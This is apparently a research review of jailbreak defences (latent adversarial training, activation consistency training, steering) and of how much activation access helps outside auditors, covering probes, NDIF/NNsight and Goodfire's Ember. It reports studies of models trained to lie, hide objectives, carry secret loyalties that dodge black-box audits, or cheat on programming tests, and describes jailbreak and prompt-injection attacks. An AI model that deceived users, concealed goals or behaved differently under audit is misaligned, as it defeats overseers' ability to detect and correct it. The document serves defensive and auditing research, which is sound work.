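Adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on image classifiers, shows a network attacked inputs until it handles them correctly. With text, finding each attack takes a long search, but hidden states, like pixels, can change by tiny amounts. Latent adversarial training therefore attacks the hidden states, and repeats two steps:

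1. Find a small change to the hidden states that makes a harmful reply as likely as possible.
2. Adjust the weights so that the model refuses despite the change.

Suppose refusal depends on the hidden state's component along v from the earlier example, and the attack can move the hidden state by a distance of at most 1. The worst change subtracts v, which turns (2, 1) into (1.4, 0.2) and reduces the component from 2.0 to 1.0. Training then adjusts the weights until the model also refuses at (1.4, 0.2).

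In an early version, *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), the attack only pushed the model away from the right answer. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used an attack that pushed the model toward specific harmful replies. They tested their full method on Llama 3 8B against attacks that write the start of the model's reply, and the success rate fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. For PAIR, it fell from 8.9% to 3.3%. The model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, training took less than 1/700 of the computation used by a method that searches for attacks in text. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the Llama 3 model by hand.

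Latent adversarial training was safer than CC-Delta under the 10-point limit on all four models that Assogba and colleagues tested, with safety scores between 79.5 and 99.8. It was also more useful on Qwen, but it lowered instruction-following scores on the other three models by 21 to 67 points. *Steering Beyond the Support* likewise reports that latent adversarial training and circuit breakers each made models refuse many more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

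A newer training method has resisted determined attackers better. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) pair each harmful request with a jailbreak version and train the model so that its hidden states for the jailbreak match the original model's hidden states for the plain request. The training compares hidden states only at the last few tokens before the reply, usually about six. These tokens are formatting markers, so they are identical in both prompts. Since the model already refuses most plain requests, matching their hidden states should make it refuse the jailbreaks too.

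Shah and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. This attack almost always broke the undefended models, but its success rate fell to near zero on three of the five defended ones. The defence was less reliable against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model reads. The attacker still succeeded on 37% of examples with one model, and both this defence and a version trained on text failed on another. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers who can compute gradients, and expect that such attackers might get through.

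### Can a model correct whatever a probe can detect?

Steering along a direction that a probe has found for a problem may not fix the problem. A probe only needs a value that correlates with the problem, and the later layers may not use that value. Suppose two hidden values are always equal and the later layers use only the first. A probe on the second would be just as accurate as a probe on the first, but changing the second would not affect the output.

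In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in hallucinations, which are false answers that a model presents as fact. They gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion weights. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73. They then steered each model along the line between its average activations for right and wrong answers, at three strengths in each direction. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model, direction and strength.

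Roy and colleagues offer two explanations. The direction may accompany hallucination without causing it, or the intervention may have been too narrow, since they changed one layer at one position, just before the answer began. CC-Delta also changes one layer, but at nearly every token. The probes were also weak, so the directions may not have represented hallucination well.

The result is weak evidence about jailbreaks, because correcting a hallucination is harder than refusing a harmful request. A model can give the same refusal to every harmful request, but correcting hallucinations requires a different fact for each question, while the steering direction stays the same. At best, steering could help the model use something it had already learned, and the smaller models had probably never learned most of the answers.

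Steering can produce refusals. Shah and colleagues took the average difference between the hidden states of a defended model and its undefended original, Qwen3 8B, and added it to the original. At a strength of 1, little changed. At 5, the model refused many more jailbreaks and almost no harmless prompts. At 10, it refused nearly all the jailbreaks, but also about 21% of the harmless prompts. This direction came from a retrained model rather than a probe, so CC-Delta is better evidence that researchers can find a useful direction just by reading activations.

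Adversarial images are more like hallucinations, because the defence has to restore one correct label out of many. They may still be easier to fix than hallucinations, since the network usually labels the original image correctly, and a vote among its middle layers can sometimes recover the right label after an attack.

### What access does each defence need?

| Defence | Access needed to build it | Access needed to test it |
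|---|---|---|
| Probe | Read | Read |
| Steering, including CC-Delta | Read | Write |
| Circuit breakers, latent adversarial training, activation consistency training | Weights and gradients | Black-box access to the retrained model |

Read access is enough for an outsider to build and test a probe. It is also enough to calculate a steering direction, but testing whether that direction works requires write access. CC-Delta also requires an SAE for the model. Assogba and colleagues used SAEs that others had published, but nobody outside the provider is likely to have one for a closed model. Training an SAE takes a very large number of activations, so the provider might have to supply one.

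Once someone has chosen the features and the strength, running CC-Delta only requires adding one fixed list of numbers to each hidden state. On the four models, this took about 0.07 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.9 to 2.2 milliseconds for running the SAE each time. An outsider could therefore send the provider a single list of numbers to test, and the provider could cap its size.

The three training methods need much more access. Their training targets are hidden states, so a service that fine-tunes a model on example conversations would not be enough. An outsider would need the weights, or a provider willing to run the outsider's training code.

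## How much do activations add to what outputs already show?

Read access is enough to build a probe, but a provider has little reason to grant it if outsiders can learn the same things from outputs. Outside auditors, who test models for safety or legal compliance, disagree about how much internal access they need. Measurements from 2026 suggest that the amount depends on what they are testing for.

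### The argument over access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors can't test a model thoroughly by sending inputs and reading replies, because there are too many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different 20-token prompts, so auditors have to guess which ones matter.

Passing many tests is also weak evidence against rare failures. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all pass is

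(1 − p)^n

If a model passes n random tests without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident only that it fails on less than about 3/n of inputs. After a million tests, that is about three inputs in a million. An attacker doesn't pick inputs at random and may search for the ones that fail.

Casper and colleagues also point out that an outsider who sees a refusal can't tell whether it came from the model or a separate filter. They add that a company that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, they argue, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer.

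Internal access also allows stronger attacks, which auditors use to find a model's worst behaviour. Many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones. For example, an attacker may compute an attack on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one, or estimate gradients from many queries. But these advantages come mostly from gradients, which read access to activations doesn't provide. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the most effective attacks on language models are prompts written by hand.

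Activations matter more for explaining failures and ruling them out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's politics. With outputs alone, the auditor can only collect examples, but access to activations also lets them test whether any classifier can use those activations to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If none can, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to users' politics. This is stronger evidence than a set of harmless examples, though a better classifier might still find a difference. Finding a classifier that works would prove less, since a model can represent a user's politics without using them in its answers.

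Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that black-box access is the necessary minimum. They compared it with access to the training data, the training procedure or the model's design without its weights. None of these is enough to establish how the finished model behaves, because the same data and design can produce many different models. Querying the finished model gives evidence about the system people will use.

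Black-box tests also reveal less about the company's technology, cost less, and let auditors try situations that haven't come up yet. The same test works on different models and still works after the company changes the architecture. A probe stops working after such a change because its weights fit one model's activations.

These positions are compatible because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. Cen and Alur say that it isn't enough for every audit and that auditors may also need logprobs or other internal information. They suggest treating an audit as a statistical test. A company benefits from sharing as little as possible if the auditor must prove that its model doesn't comply with the law, but it has a reason to offer more access if it must prove compliance itself.

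They overstate the case for black-box testing when they write that its results are guaranteed to match how an AI system would behave in practice. This is true only if the company returns the model's real answers and the model doesn't behave differently during testing.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Sarah Cen later helped to test what happens when a company returns false answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) is the most direct measurement so far of how much internal access helps an auditor. It simulated three kinds of audit and varied three resources in each: how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries they could make, and how large a probe they could train. The lowest level of access was the output alone. Higher levels added logits or logprobs, then hidden layers one at a time, starting with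 the one nearest the output.

The researchers trained a probe 64 times for every combination of resources and plotted the best scores as maps. A map might have access on one axis and the number of queries on the other, with curves joining the combinations that score the same. Where a curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less access with more queries. Where it runs parallel to an axis, more of that axis's resource doesn't change the score. The curves depend on the probe designs the researchers tried, so an auditor with a better method might need fewer resources to reach the same score.

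**Detecting lies.** The first audit used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. A system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about a simple fact, such as whether Bishkek is a city. The probe then had to decide whether the reply was a lie. These are the average AUROCs for the largest probe:

| What the probe reads | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
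|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.698 | 0.863 |
| The above and a summary of the logprobs | 0.727 | 0.904 |
| The above and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.924 | 0.981 |
| The above and five more layers | 0.941 | 0.993 |

On average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. The layer nearest the output helped most when data was scarce, adding about 0.20 with 100 transcripts and 0.08 with 3,000. An auditor with that layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better (0.92) than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90).

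Whether 30 times as much data could make up for the lack of a hidden layer depended on the model. On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave 0.883, which beat the 0.849 from 100 transcripts with one hidden layer. On Qwen, the larger set gave 0.884, well below the 0.983 from the smaller set with one hidden layer.

Part of the benefit may come from how Goyal and colleagues set up the test. They didn't give the probe the system prompt, but they computed the hidden states with that prompt in place, so the hidden states may have contained traces of the instruction to lie. They acknowledge that their probes may have learned to detect this instruction, which an auditor who could read the system prompt would find without a probe.

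The probes did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new test, the user announced a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question, and the model lied by choosing a wrong letter. In another, it falsely denied knowing the answer. In the third, it gave the opposite of its usual description of its own character.

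| Kind of lie | Model | Question and reply only | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letter | Llama | 0.411 | 0.492 |
| Wrong letter | Mistral | 0.455 | 0.471 |
| Wrong letter | Qwen | 0.530 | 0.743 |
| Denied knowledge | Llama | 0.539 | 0.559 |
| Denied knowledge | Mistral | 0.405 | 0.678 |
| Denied knowledge | Qwen | 0.628 | 0.870 |
| False self-description | Llama | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| False self-description | Gemma | 0.654 | 0.793 |

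Probes with full access still outscored those given only the question and reply in all eight cases, by an average of 0.13. But several of the full-access probes were close to guessing, and an auditor could not know in advance which ones. More access sometimes lowered scores. On the wrong-letter lies, the Llama and Mistral probes scored 0.570 and 0.558 with logprobs but no hidden layers, and lower with full access. Once probes could read hidden layers, more training data also slightly lowered the average score on new lies, probably because they learned more details that applied only to the kind of lie they were trained on.

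The second audit used 1,500 small classifiers to test whether an auditor could detect manipulated answers. When given an input, a dishonest developer returned the model's response to a different input, chosen because it produced the opposite label with similar confidence. With predictions alone, the AUROC was about 0.50 however much data or computing power the auditor had. Logits added 0.08 on average and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added another 0.05.

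Layers near the input can retain details that later layers discard, so they are a better check on which input the developer used. In the two-pixel network, suppose an auditor sends (3, 1), but the developer runs the network on (1, 3) instead and returns the result. The label and logits are what the auditor would expect, but the hidden values are (0, 2) instead of (2, 0).

The third audit measured fairness by estimating the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes. The small benefit from access is unsurprising, because the outputs define the quantity the auditor wants.

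### What carries over to adversarial inputs?

None of these three audits diagnosed adversarial inputs, so their exact scores and exchange rates don't apply to that problem, but a few of their broader findings probably do.

The output alone can't reveal an attack that produces a normal-looking output. A classifier may label a tampered photograph of a panda "armadillo", just as it would a real photograph of an armadillo. This resembles the manipulation audit, where predictions alone were useless. But someone investigating a suspicious photograph or prompt also has the input and can examine it with other tools. It is therefore more useful to compare activations with everything else the investigator can see than with outputs alone.

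Schwarz's tests of harmful requests come closer to making this comparison. Probes did better than text-only classifiers when both were trained on matched pairs, but the text already provided most of the information.

Attack detectors have a weakness similar to the one seen with unfamiliar lies. Lee and colleagues' image detector and Schwarz's original probes both did much worse on some inputs unlike those used to tune them. An outsider with access to activations should therefore expect high scores on familiar attacks and test separately on new ones.

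The lie-detection finding that one layer near the output is nearly enough is much less likely to carry over to adversarial inputs. Goyal and colleagues added layers in a fixed order, so each layer could improve the results only by supplying information that the layers added before it lacked. They did not test whether a middle layer alone would have worked as well or better. For altered images, Carrara and colleagues' detector worked best at layers between the earliest and the last. A provider that exposed only the final hidden layer because of the lie-detection results could leave out the most useful layer for finding attacks.

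The simulated audits also did not include an attacker who changed inputs to fool the probe. More data or a larger probe may do little against such an attacker, so the trade-off curves could look quite different if one were present.

### Comparing access on real attacks

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison on attacks in *MechAudit-40*. They collected 40 methods of attacking language models in eight categories, including jailbreaks, instructions hidden in documents, poisoned databases and backdoors (secret triggers planted in a model during training). They ran these attacks on five open-weight models and tried to identify each method's category using only what they had learned from the other 39.

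In one version of the test, the researchers measured how far each attack moved the hidden states at every layer, compared with a clean version of the same task. They summarised the result in eight numbers per model, including the average shift and the depth at which it peaked. The other version used only behaviour, measured by how often the attack succeeded and how often the model refused.

Hidden states alone identified the right category 82.5% of the time and behaviour alone 85.0%, compared with about 12.5% for guessing. Using both also gave 85.0%, so adding hidden states did not improve on behaviour alone.

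This is some evidence against needing activations, but the test was unlike a real investigation. Both versions used averages over hundreds of runs, whereas an investigator may have only one suspicious prompt and no success rate to look up. The eight numbers also left out most of the information in the hidden states. The researchers defined success differently for different kinds of attack, which may have made the categories easier to tell apart by their success rates.

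Guo and colleagues also built a detector that reads the hidden states from a single run. It caught 81.1% of runs from attack methods it had not trained on, with a false-alarm rate of 0.70%. When they held out an entire category, it still caught 78.1%. The detector can flag a failed attack, which an investigator reading only the reply could easily miss. But an alarm doesn't show whether an attack worked, and the researchers did not test the detector against attackers trying to evade it.

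Their measurements are another reason not to rely on a single layer. The shift in hidden states typically peaked about halfway through Llama and 62% of the way through a DeepSeek model, but near the end of the other three models. The layer with the largest shift isn't necessarily the best place to detect an attack, but the differences between models suggest that a provider should let researchers compare several layers.

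Investigators may need other records more than activations to find the cause of an attack. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm using the assistant could look for malicious instructions in its prompts, logs and document database without access to the model's internals. Only the model's provider could check for poisoned training data. An outside regulator who saw only inputs and outputs would have to infer the cause from the assistant's behaviour, with less confidence. The paper presents a framework rather than an experiment, but it notes that activations exist only briefly and companies rarely save them. An investigator may therefore have to run the input again, which can give different results if the provider has since updated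 the model.

### Looking for hidden objectives

Auditors may also want to find a flaw in a model before anyone exploits it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, four teams competed to discover an objective that the researchers had secretly trained into a language model, and three succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, the teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to an API missed it.

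This experiment is often relevant to arguments for deeper access, but it doesn't show how much activations contributed. Training data may contain direct evidence of what a model learned, and weights allow a team to do far more than read activations. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also have affected the results.

Black-box audits, which use only inputs and outputs, can miss planted behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to favour a particular person or group under certain conditions. Black-box audits of these models failed to find the loyalty unless the auditor knew whom it served. Even when the auditor knew both the beneficiary and the trigger, one model without the loyalty training gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of conversations, so the trained models were hard to pick out. However, these results don't show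 that activations would have done better.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) directly compared what activations and outputs reveal. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model with different tools and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers counted an investigation as successful if any guess was right.

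With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, none of which used activations, raised this to 51.6–58.0%. They had another model write many varied prompts, then made the target complete raw text, write the user's next message or continue a reply already started for it. Every tool that read or changed activations did worse than these three. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered targets produced false confessions.

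Activations did help in some cases. For models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing, tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In one of these models, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see SAE features. It succeeded in 14 attempts with a tool that describes activations in plain language, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

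The agent was part of the problem. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features about programming problems, but the agent didn't work out what they meant. A more capable agent might make better use of the same features, so these results may underestimate how much activations can add. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find inside a model than ones that arise naturally.

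For now, a provider that wants to help outsiders find hidden behaviours could start by giving them more control over the prompt. The three best tools require the caller to write the start of the model's reply or change the usual chat format. A chat window doesn't allow this, but a provider could offer it without exposing activations.

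## How can an API expose activations without handing over the model?

A provider can expose activations while keeping the weights on its own servers, but it has to decide what to send back. It could return the raw activations, turn them into labelled features first, run an outside researcher's analysis itself and return the result, or return only a score from a probe it has approved. This choice determines which studies of adversarial inputs outsiders can carry out and how much data the provider has to send, which ranges from a few bytes to more than a gigabyte per prompt.

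### How much data would each design send?

Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each hidden state. At two bytes per number, the hidden states for one token take up

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.3 MB. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 1.3 GB, although its text takes up only about 4 kB. A single layer produces about 16 MB for the same prompt, and a probe's score takes a few bytes.

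Labelled features need less space than raw activations because few of them are active at once. Goodfire, a company that studies and edits the internals of AI models, reports an average of 121 active features per token for an SAE on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, January 2025). If the provider uses four bytes to identify each active feature and two for its strength, the features for 1,000 tokens take up about 0.7 MB, less than a twentieth of the raw activations from that layer.

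If a researcher trained a probe on 2,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, the raw activations from all layers would total 2.6 TB and take about 12 hours to download at 60 MB per second. One layer would take about nine minutes. Sending only the last token's hidden states from every layer would reduce the total to 2.6 GB, but would rule out probes that score every token.

| What the provider returns | Data for a 1,000-token prompt | What an outsider can do with it |
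|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 1.3 GB for all layers, 16 MB for one | Train probes and SAEs, measure distances from normal activations, compare layers |
| Labelled features | About 0.7 MB for one layer | Find features that an attack strengthens or weakens, train a classifier on them |
| The result of the outsider's own analysis | 320 bytes for one number per layer | Anything the provider permits, possibly including patching and steering |
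| A score from an approved probe | A few bytes | Check which inputs the probe catches, misses or wrongly flags |

### What can outsiders still study?

Raw activations give the most freedom to anyone who needs only read access. An outsider could build a nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis detector, try every layer, and reanalyse the same data later with a better method. But downloaded activations can't be used for activation patching or to test steering defences, because both require changing activations during a run. Raw activations can also reveal what users typed and may help someone copy the model.

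With labelled features, an outsider can see what a jailbreak changes in terms that people understand, and can look for consistent shifts, as CC-Delta does. But they can study only the layers for which the provider has trained an SAE, and can't see anything the SAE fails to capture. The provider also decides which features to show.

If the provider runs the outsider's analysis, the outsider can in principle do everything that raw activations allow, and can also change activations. The provider has to limit what each analysis returns, because an analysis could otherwise copy out the activations. Even a strict limit only slows the copying. At 320 bytes per request, someone could collect one token's full hidden state from one layer in 52 requests. The outsider also has to trust the provider to run the analysis honestly, and the provider can see what the outsider is testing.

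Scores from an approved probe let outsiders check the probe, but not look for new signs of an attack or find the layer where an attack takes effect. Schwarz's test with matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests used only the probes' scores, so an outsider could repeat it through such an API on a closed model (one whose weights the company keeps private). If the provider returned a score for every token, which is only about 4 kB for 1,000 tokens, the outsider could also see whether technical terms were causing false alarms. Attackers could use the same scores to find prompts that the probe misses.

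### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a working system for running outsiders' analyses on a shared server. NNsight is a free software library that researchers use to write experiments on a model's internals. NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is a service based at Northeastern University that runs these experiments on large open-weight models.

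NDIF exists because downloading a large model is much easier than running it. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 GB of memory, roughly ten times what one high-end processor of the time could hold. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where random guessing would score 25%.

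Python normally runs each line of code as soon as it reaches it, which doesn't work when the line refers to activations that a remote server hasn't computed yet. NNsight solves this with deferred execution. The researcher puts the experiment inside a marked block of code, and NNsight records the instructions and runs them only after the block ends, either on the researcher's computer or, with the setting "remote=True", on NDIF.

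In one example, the researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and sets three hidden values in one layer to 10, which makes the model continue with "lie" instead of "truth". The experiment takes three lines of code that look like ordinary PyTorch, a library many researchers use to build and run neural networks.

**The intervention graph.** NNsight stores the recorded experiment as a graph, a diagram of values and operations with arrows to show which values go into which operations. The model's own computation is a graph of the same kind. Two types of arrow connect them:

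- A getter carries a value from the model into the researcher's calculation, which provides read access.
- A setter carries a value from the researcher's calculation back into the model, which provides write access.

The combined graph can't contain a loop. For example, a researcher can't use layer 60's activations to change layer 20's in the same run, because layer 60 depends on layer 20. But the researcher can copy layer 20's activations from one prompt's run into another's, because neither set of activations depends on the other.

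NDIF keeps one copy of each model in memory and runs many users' graphs on it. A setter affects only the run it belongs to, so one researcher's changes don't alter the model for anyone else.

Anthropic built a system called Garçon for its own researchers. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, it lets them attach any code to a model, which makes it unsafe for several people to share one copy. Each user therefore needs a separate copy, and two people studying a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need 1.6 TB of memory between them. A graph avoids this problem by restricting researchers to a known set of operations. The set includes all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations on lists and tables of numbers, so the restriction rules out few experiments.

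### One experiment from request to result

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a jailbreak takes effect in Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same dimensions as Llama 3.3 70B. One prompt contains only a forbidden request. The other contains the same request inside a role-play story. Together they have 1,000 tokens. For the tokens of the request, the researcher wants the relative change in the hidden states after each layer, the measure that Liao and colleagues applied to altered images. The experiment would run as follows:

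1. The researcher's computer downloads a description of the model's layers, without the weights. The researcher writes code that runs both prompts, calculates the relative change for each token of the request, and averages it at each layer. A save instruction marks the 80 averages as the values to return.
2. When the block of code ends, NNsight turns the instructions into an intervention graph. It can first test the code with placeholders of the right size, which catches mistakes such as subtracting two lists of different lengths.
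3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as text in a standard format, JSON. NDIF's front-end server passes it to the machines that hold the model. If the model is too big for one processor, every processor gets the whole graph but holds only part of the weights.
4. The model processes both prompts. As each layer finishes, the getters copy its hidden states into the researcher's calculation, which reduces them to one number.
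5. NDIF puts the 80 numbers in storage and notifies the researcher's computer. NNsight then downloads them, and the researcher can use them like any other numbers in the program.

The 80 numbers take up 320 bytes at four bytes each, while the raw hidden states for both prompts take up about four million times as much. The researcher could plot the numbers to see where the two runs diverge. A third prompt with the request inside a neutral wrapper would provide a baseline.

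If the gap widened sharply at layer 30, the researcher could send a second experiment that uses a setter to copy the request's hidden states at that layer from the plain run into the jailbreak run. The experiment would return only the change in the logit for the first word of a refusal. A large rise would suggest that the jailbreak works partly by changing those hidden states.

### How fast is it?

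Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed NNsight and NDIF on activation patching, using 32 examples from a standard language task. On the researcher's own hardware, NNsight was about as fast as three similar libraries. All four took roughly a third of a second on Llama 3.1 8B.

The team then compared running experiments on NDIF with loading the model onto a machine reserved for one researcher, using models with between 125 million and 66 billion weights. On the reserved machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to the model's size, while NDIF already had the models in memory. Communication with NDIF added a roughly constant delay, and NDIF was faster for models with at least 3 billion weights. Loading time matters less to a researcher who loads a model once and then runs hundreds of experiments, but that researcher still needs a machine with enough memory to hold the model.

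A comparison of NDIF with Petals tested how moving activations over a network affects speed. Petals is software that splits a large model between many people's computers, and it can return hidden states to the user. Over a network that carried about 60 MB per second, the two systems took similar times to run a model normally, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching. Petals had to send the hidden states to the user's computer, wait for them to be changed and receive them back, while NDIF changed them on the server and returned only the final measurement.

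### What NDIF offers now

NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Researchers can use Workbench to run experiments in a web browser without writing code. A third-party guide on skills.cat lists Llama 3.1 in three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion weights) and DeepSeek-R1 models as available, but refers readers to NDIF for the current selection. All of these models have public weights.

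### The European pilot

NDIF's software is also free, so other institutions can set up their own version. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Sixteen researchers from seven European countries used it between May 12 and June 25, 2025, for experiments on three open-weight models. Use peaked towards the end of the pilot at more than 700 requests in a day.

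Transferring raw activations was a problem for eDIF too. Some downloads took up to 30 minutes, and Heithoff and colleagues report that limited bandwidth delayed some of the research. Participants asked for compressed results and for a way to combine several steps in one job, such as selecting the strongest activations and then training a probe on them. Some also wanted to train SAEs and similar tools on the server, which eDIF didn't directly support.

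The pilot had eight graphics processors with 48 GB of memory each. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, needed five, and a model with 8 billion weights needed two. GPT-2 small took up the last processor, although its weights fill only about 0.25 GB at two bytes each, because the software couldn't put two models on the same processor. Models spread over several processors sometimes crashed.

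Users rated eDIF's ease of use at 4.2 out of 5, and about half estimated that it saved them 10% to 30% of their time. Few participants gave feedback, so these figures may not represent the whole group. The pilot suggests that a small university can run such a service, but it is weaker evidence that the service is ready for heavy use.

### Ember, a commercial API for features

Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024 as a paid alternative to working with raw activations. Users sent text to Llama 3.3 70B or Llama 3.1 8B and could see the model's reply and which SAE features were active. They could also change those features.

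Goodfire's *Quickstart* describes several functions that would suit a study of jailbreaks. A user could:

- submit two sets of conversations, such as jailbreaks and harmless requests, and get back the features that distinguish them
- list the strongest features for each token
- export feature activations to train a classifier
- stop a reply when a chosen feature became too strong
- change one set of features whenever another set was active

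Goodfire used the last of these in a defence that strengthened a refusal feature when it detected a jailbreak. The company said this made the model much harder to jailbreak "without affecting performance, latency or cost". The claim about performance needs caution, because the steering defences that Assogba and colleagues tested made models worse at following instructions.

*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes another Goodfire experiment, in which feature steering made the model less accurate. Goodfire asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while strengthening a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.6, the model talked like a pirate and got most of its facts right. At 1, many of the facts were wrong, and at 1.4 all of them were. The language model that graded the replies still gave high scores at 1.4, so an automatic test of the steering would have missed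 the errors.

### Ember's safeguards

Goodfire removed features that it associated with dangerous content, explicit material or malicious behaviour. In total, it removed about 3.5% of the features for Llama 3.3 70B and 30% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both figures include dead features, which never activate, so it is unclear how many harmful features Goodfire removed. The company also filtered users' inputs and the model's outputs.

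These measures make sense for a public product, but they interfere with research on attacks. A researcher studying a jailbreak would want to check early on whether it activates a feature for malicious requests, but that feature may have been removed, and an input filter may block the jailbreak before the model processes it. A study that used only the remaining features could wrongly conclude that a jailbreak leaves no trace of harmful intent. Goodfire partly addressed this by letting safety researchers request access to the removed features, and assessed each request individually.

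Removing the features would not have protected much against a determined attacker, because anyone can download Llama and train an SAE on it. Goodfire argued that releasing SAEs for the open models of the time would not meaningfully increase serious risks such as biological weapons, because the models were not capable enough. The same filter would matter more on a much more capable closed model, because outsiders could not get around it by training their own SAE.

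### Why did Ember close?

Goodfire says it no longer supports Ember's API. Its article on Llama 3.3 70B and its earlier *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* now open with notes from February 2026 that the company has deprecated its SAE demonstration and API. Neither note gives a reason.

Comments by Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, suggest possible reasons for closing the API, though Deng did not present them as such. In an interview that month, Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Deng said that steering with the company's first API had not worked as well as prompting or fine-tuning. Deng also said that probes trained on raw activations often detected harmful intent, hallucinations and private data better than probes trained on SAE features. One exception was a system for the Japanese retailer Rakuten that finds personal information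 in text, where SAE features coped better with noisy training data.

Goodfire's business had changed too. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, also from February 2026, describes a platform that the company uses for its own research and with selected partners. Goodfire now sells a product called Silico, which costs businesses $1,000 per user per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes Silico as a product for teams that train or fine-tune their own models, so it doesn't replace Ember for an outsider who wants to study a model through somebody else's API.

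Deng's remark about probes matters when a provider chooses between raw activations and labelled features. Labelled features may leave out information that a probe could use to detect a known kind of attack. They are more useful for exploring an attack that nobody has labelled yet.

### Neuronpedia and other software

Ember's features remained available after its API closed because Goodfire had published the SAEs. Neuronpedia, a website where people look up and test features, began running Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B in late 2025. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* describes an API that returns the strongest features for a prompt or for each of its tokens, and allows steering. The website still listed these features in July 2026, five months after Goodfire's notice.

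At launch, each request to this API could contain up to four prompts of 256 tokens. That is enough to compare a short jailbreak with the plain request, but not to study the long prompts and conversations that Google's probes had trouble with. The SAE also covers only layer 50, so a researcher can't use it to trace an attack's effects from layer to layer.

Neuronpedia now uses NNsight to run several models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. One system can therefore supply both labelled features and the results of custom experiments.

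Companies that run open-weight models for customers usually use software built for speed. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that three common packages (vLLM, Hugging Face's TGI and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM) offered only black-box access. But engineers can modify such software. In the Latent Space interview, Goodfire's Mark Bissell demonstrated a version of another package, SGLang, modified to change features inside Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights, while it was answering. The model switched to Gen Z slang partway through a programming task and could still use its tools. Bissell called the demonstration "pretty hacky", but it shows that size is not a fundamental obstacle to write access.

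### Could a company serve a closed model this way?

NDIF, eDIF, Ember and Neuronpedia have all served only models with public weights. They mainly save researchers the trouble and expense of running the models themselves. Garçon comes closest to an exception, since Anthropic's models are closed, but it is for the company's own staff.

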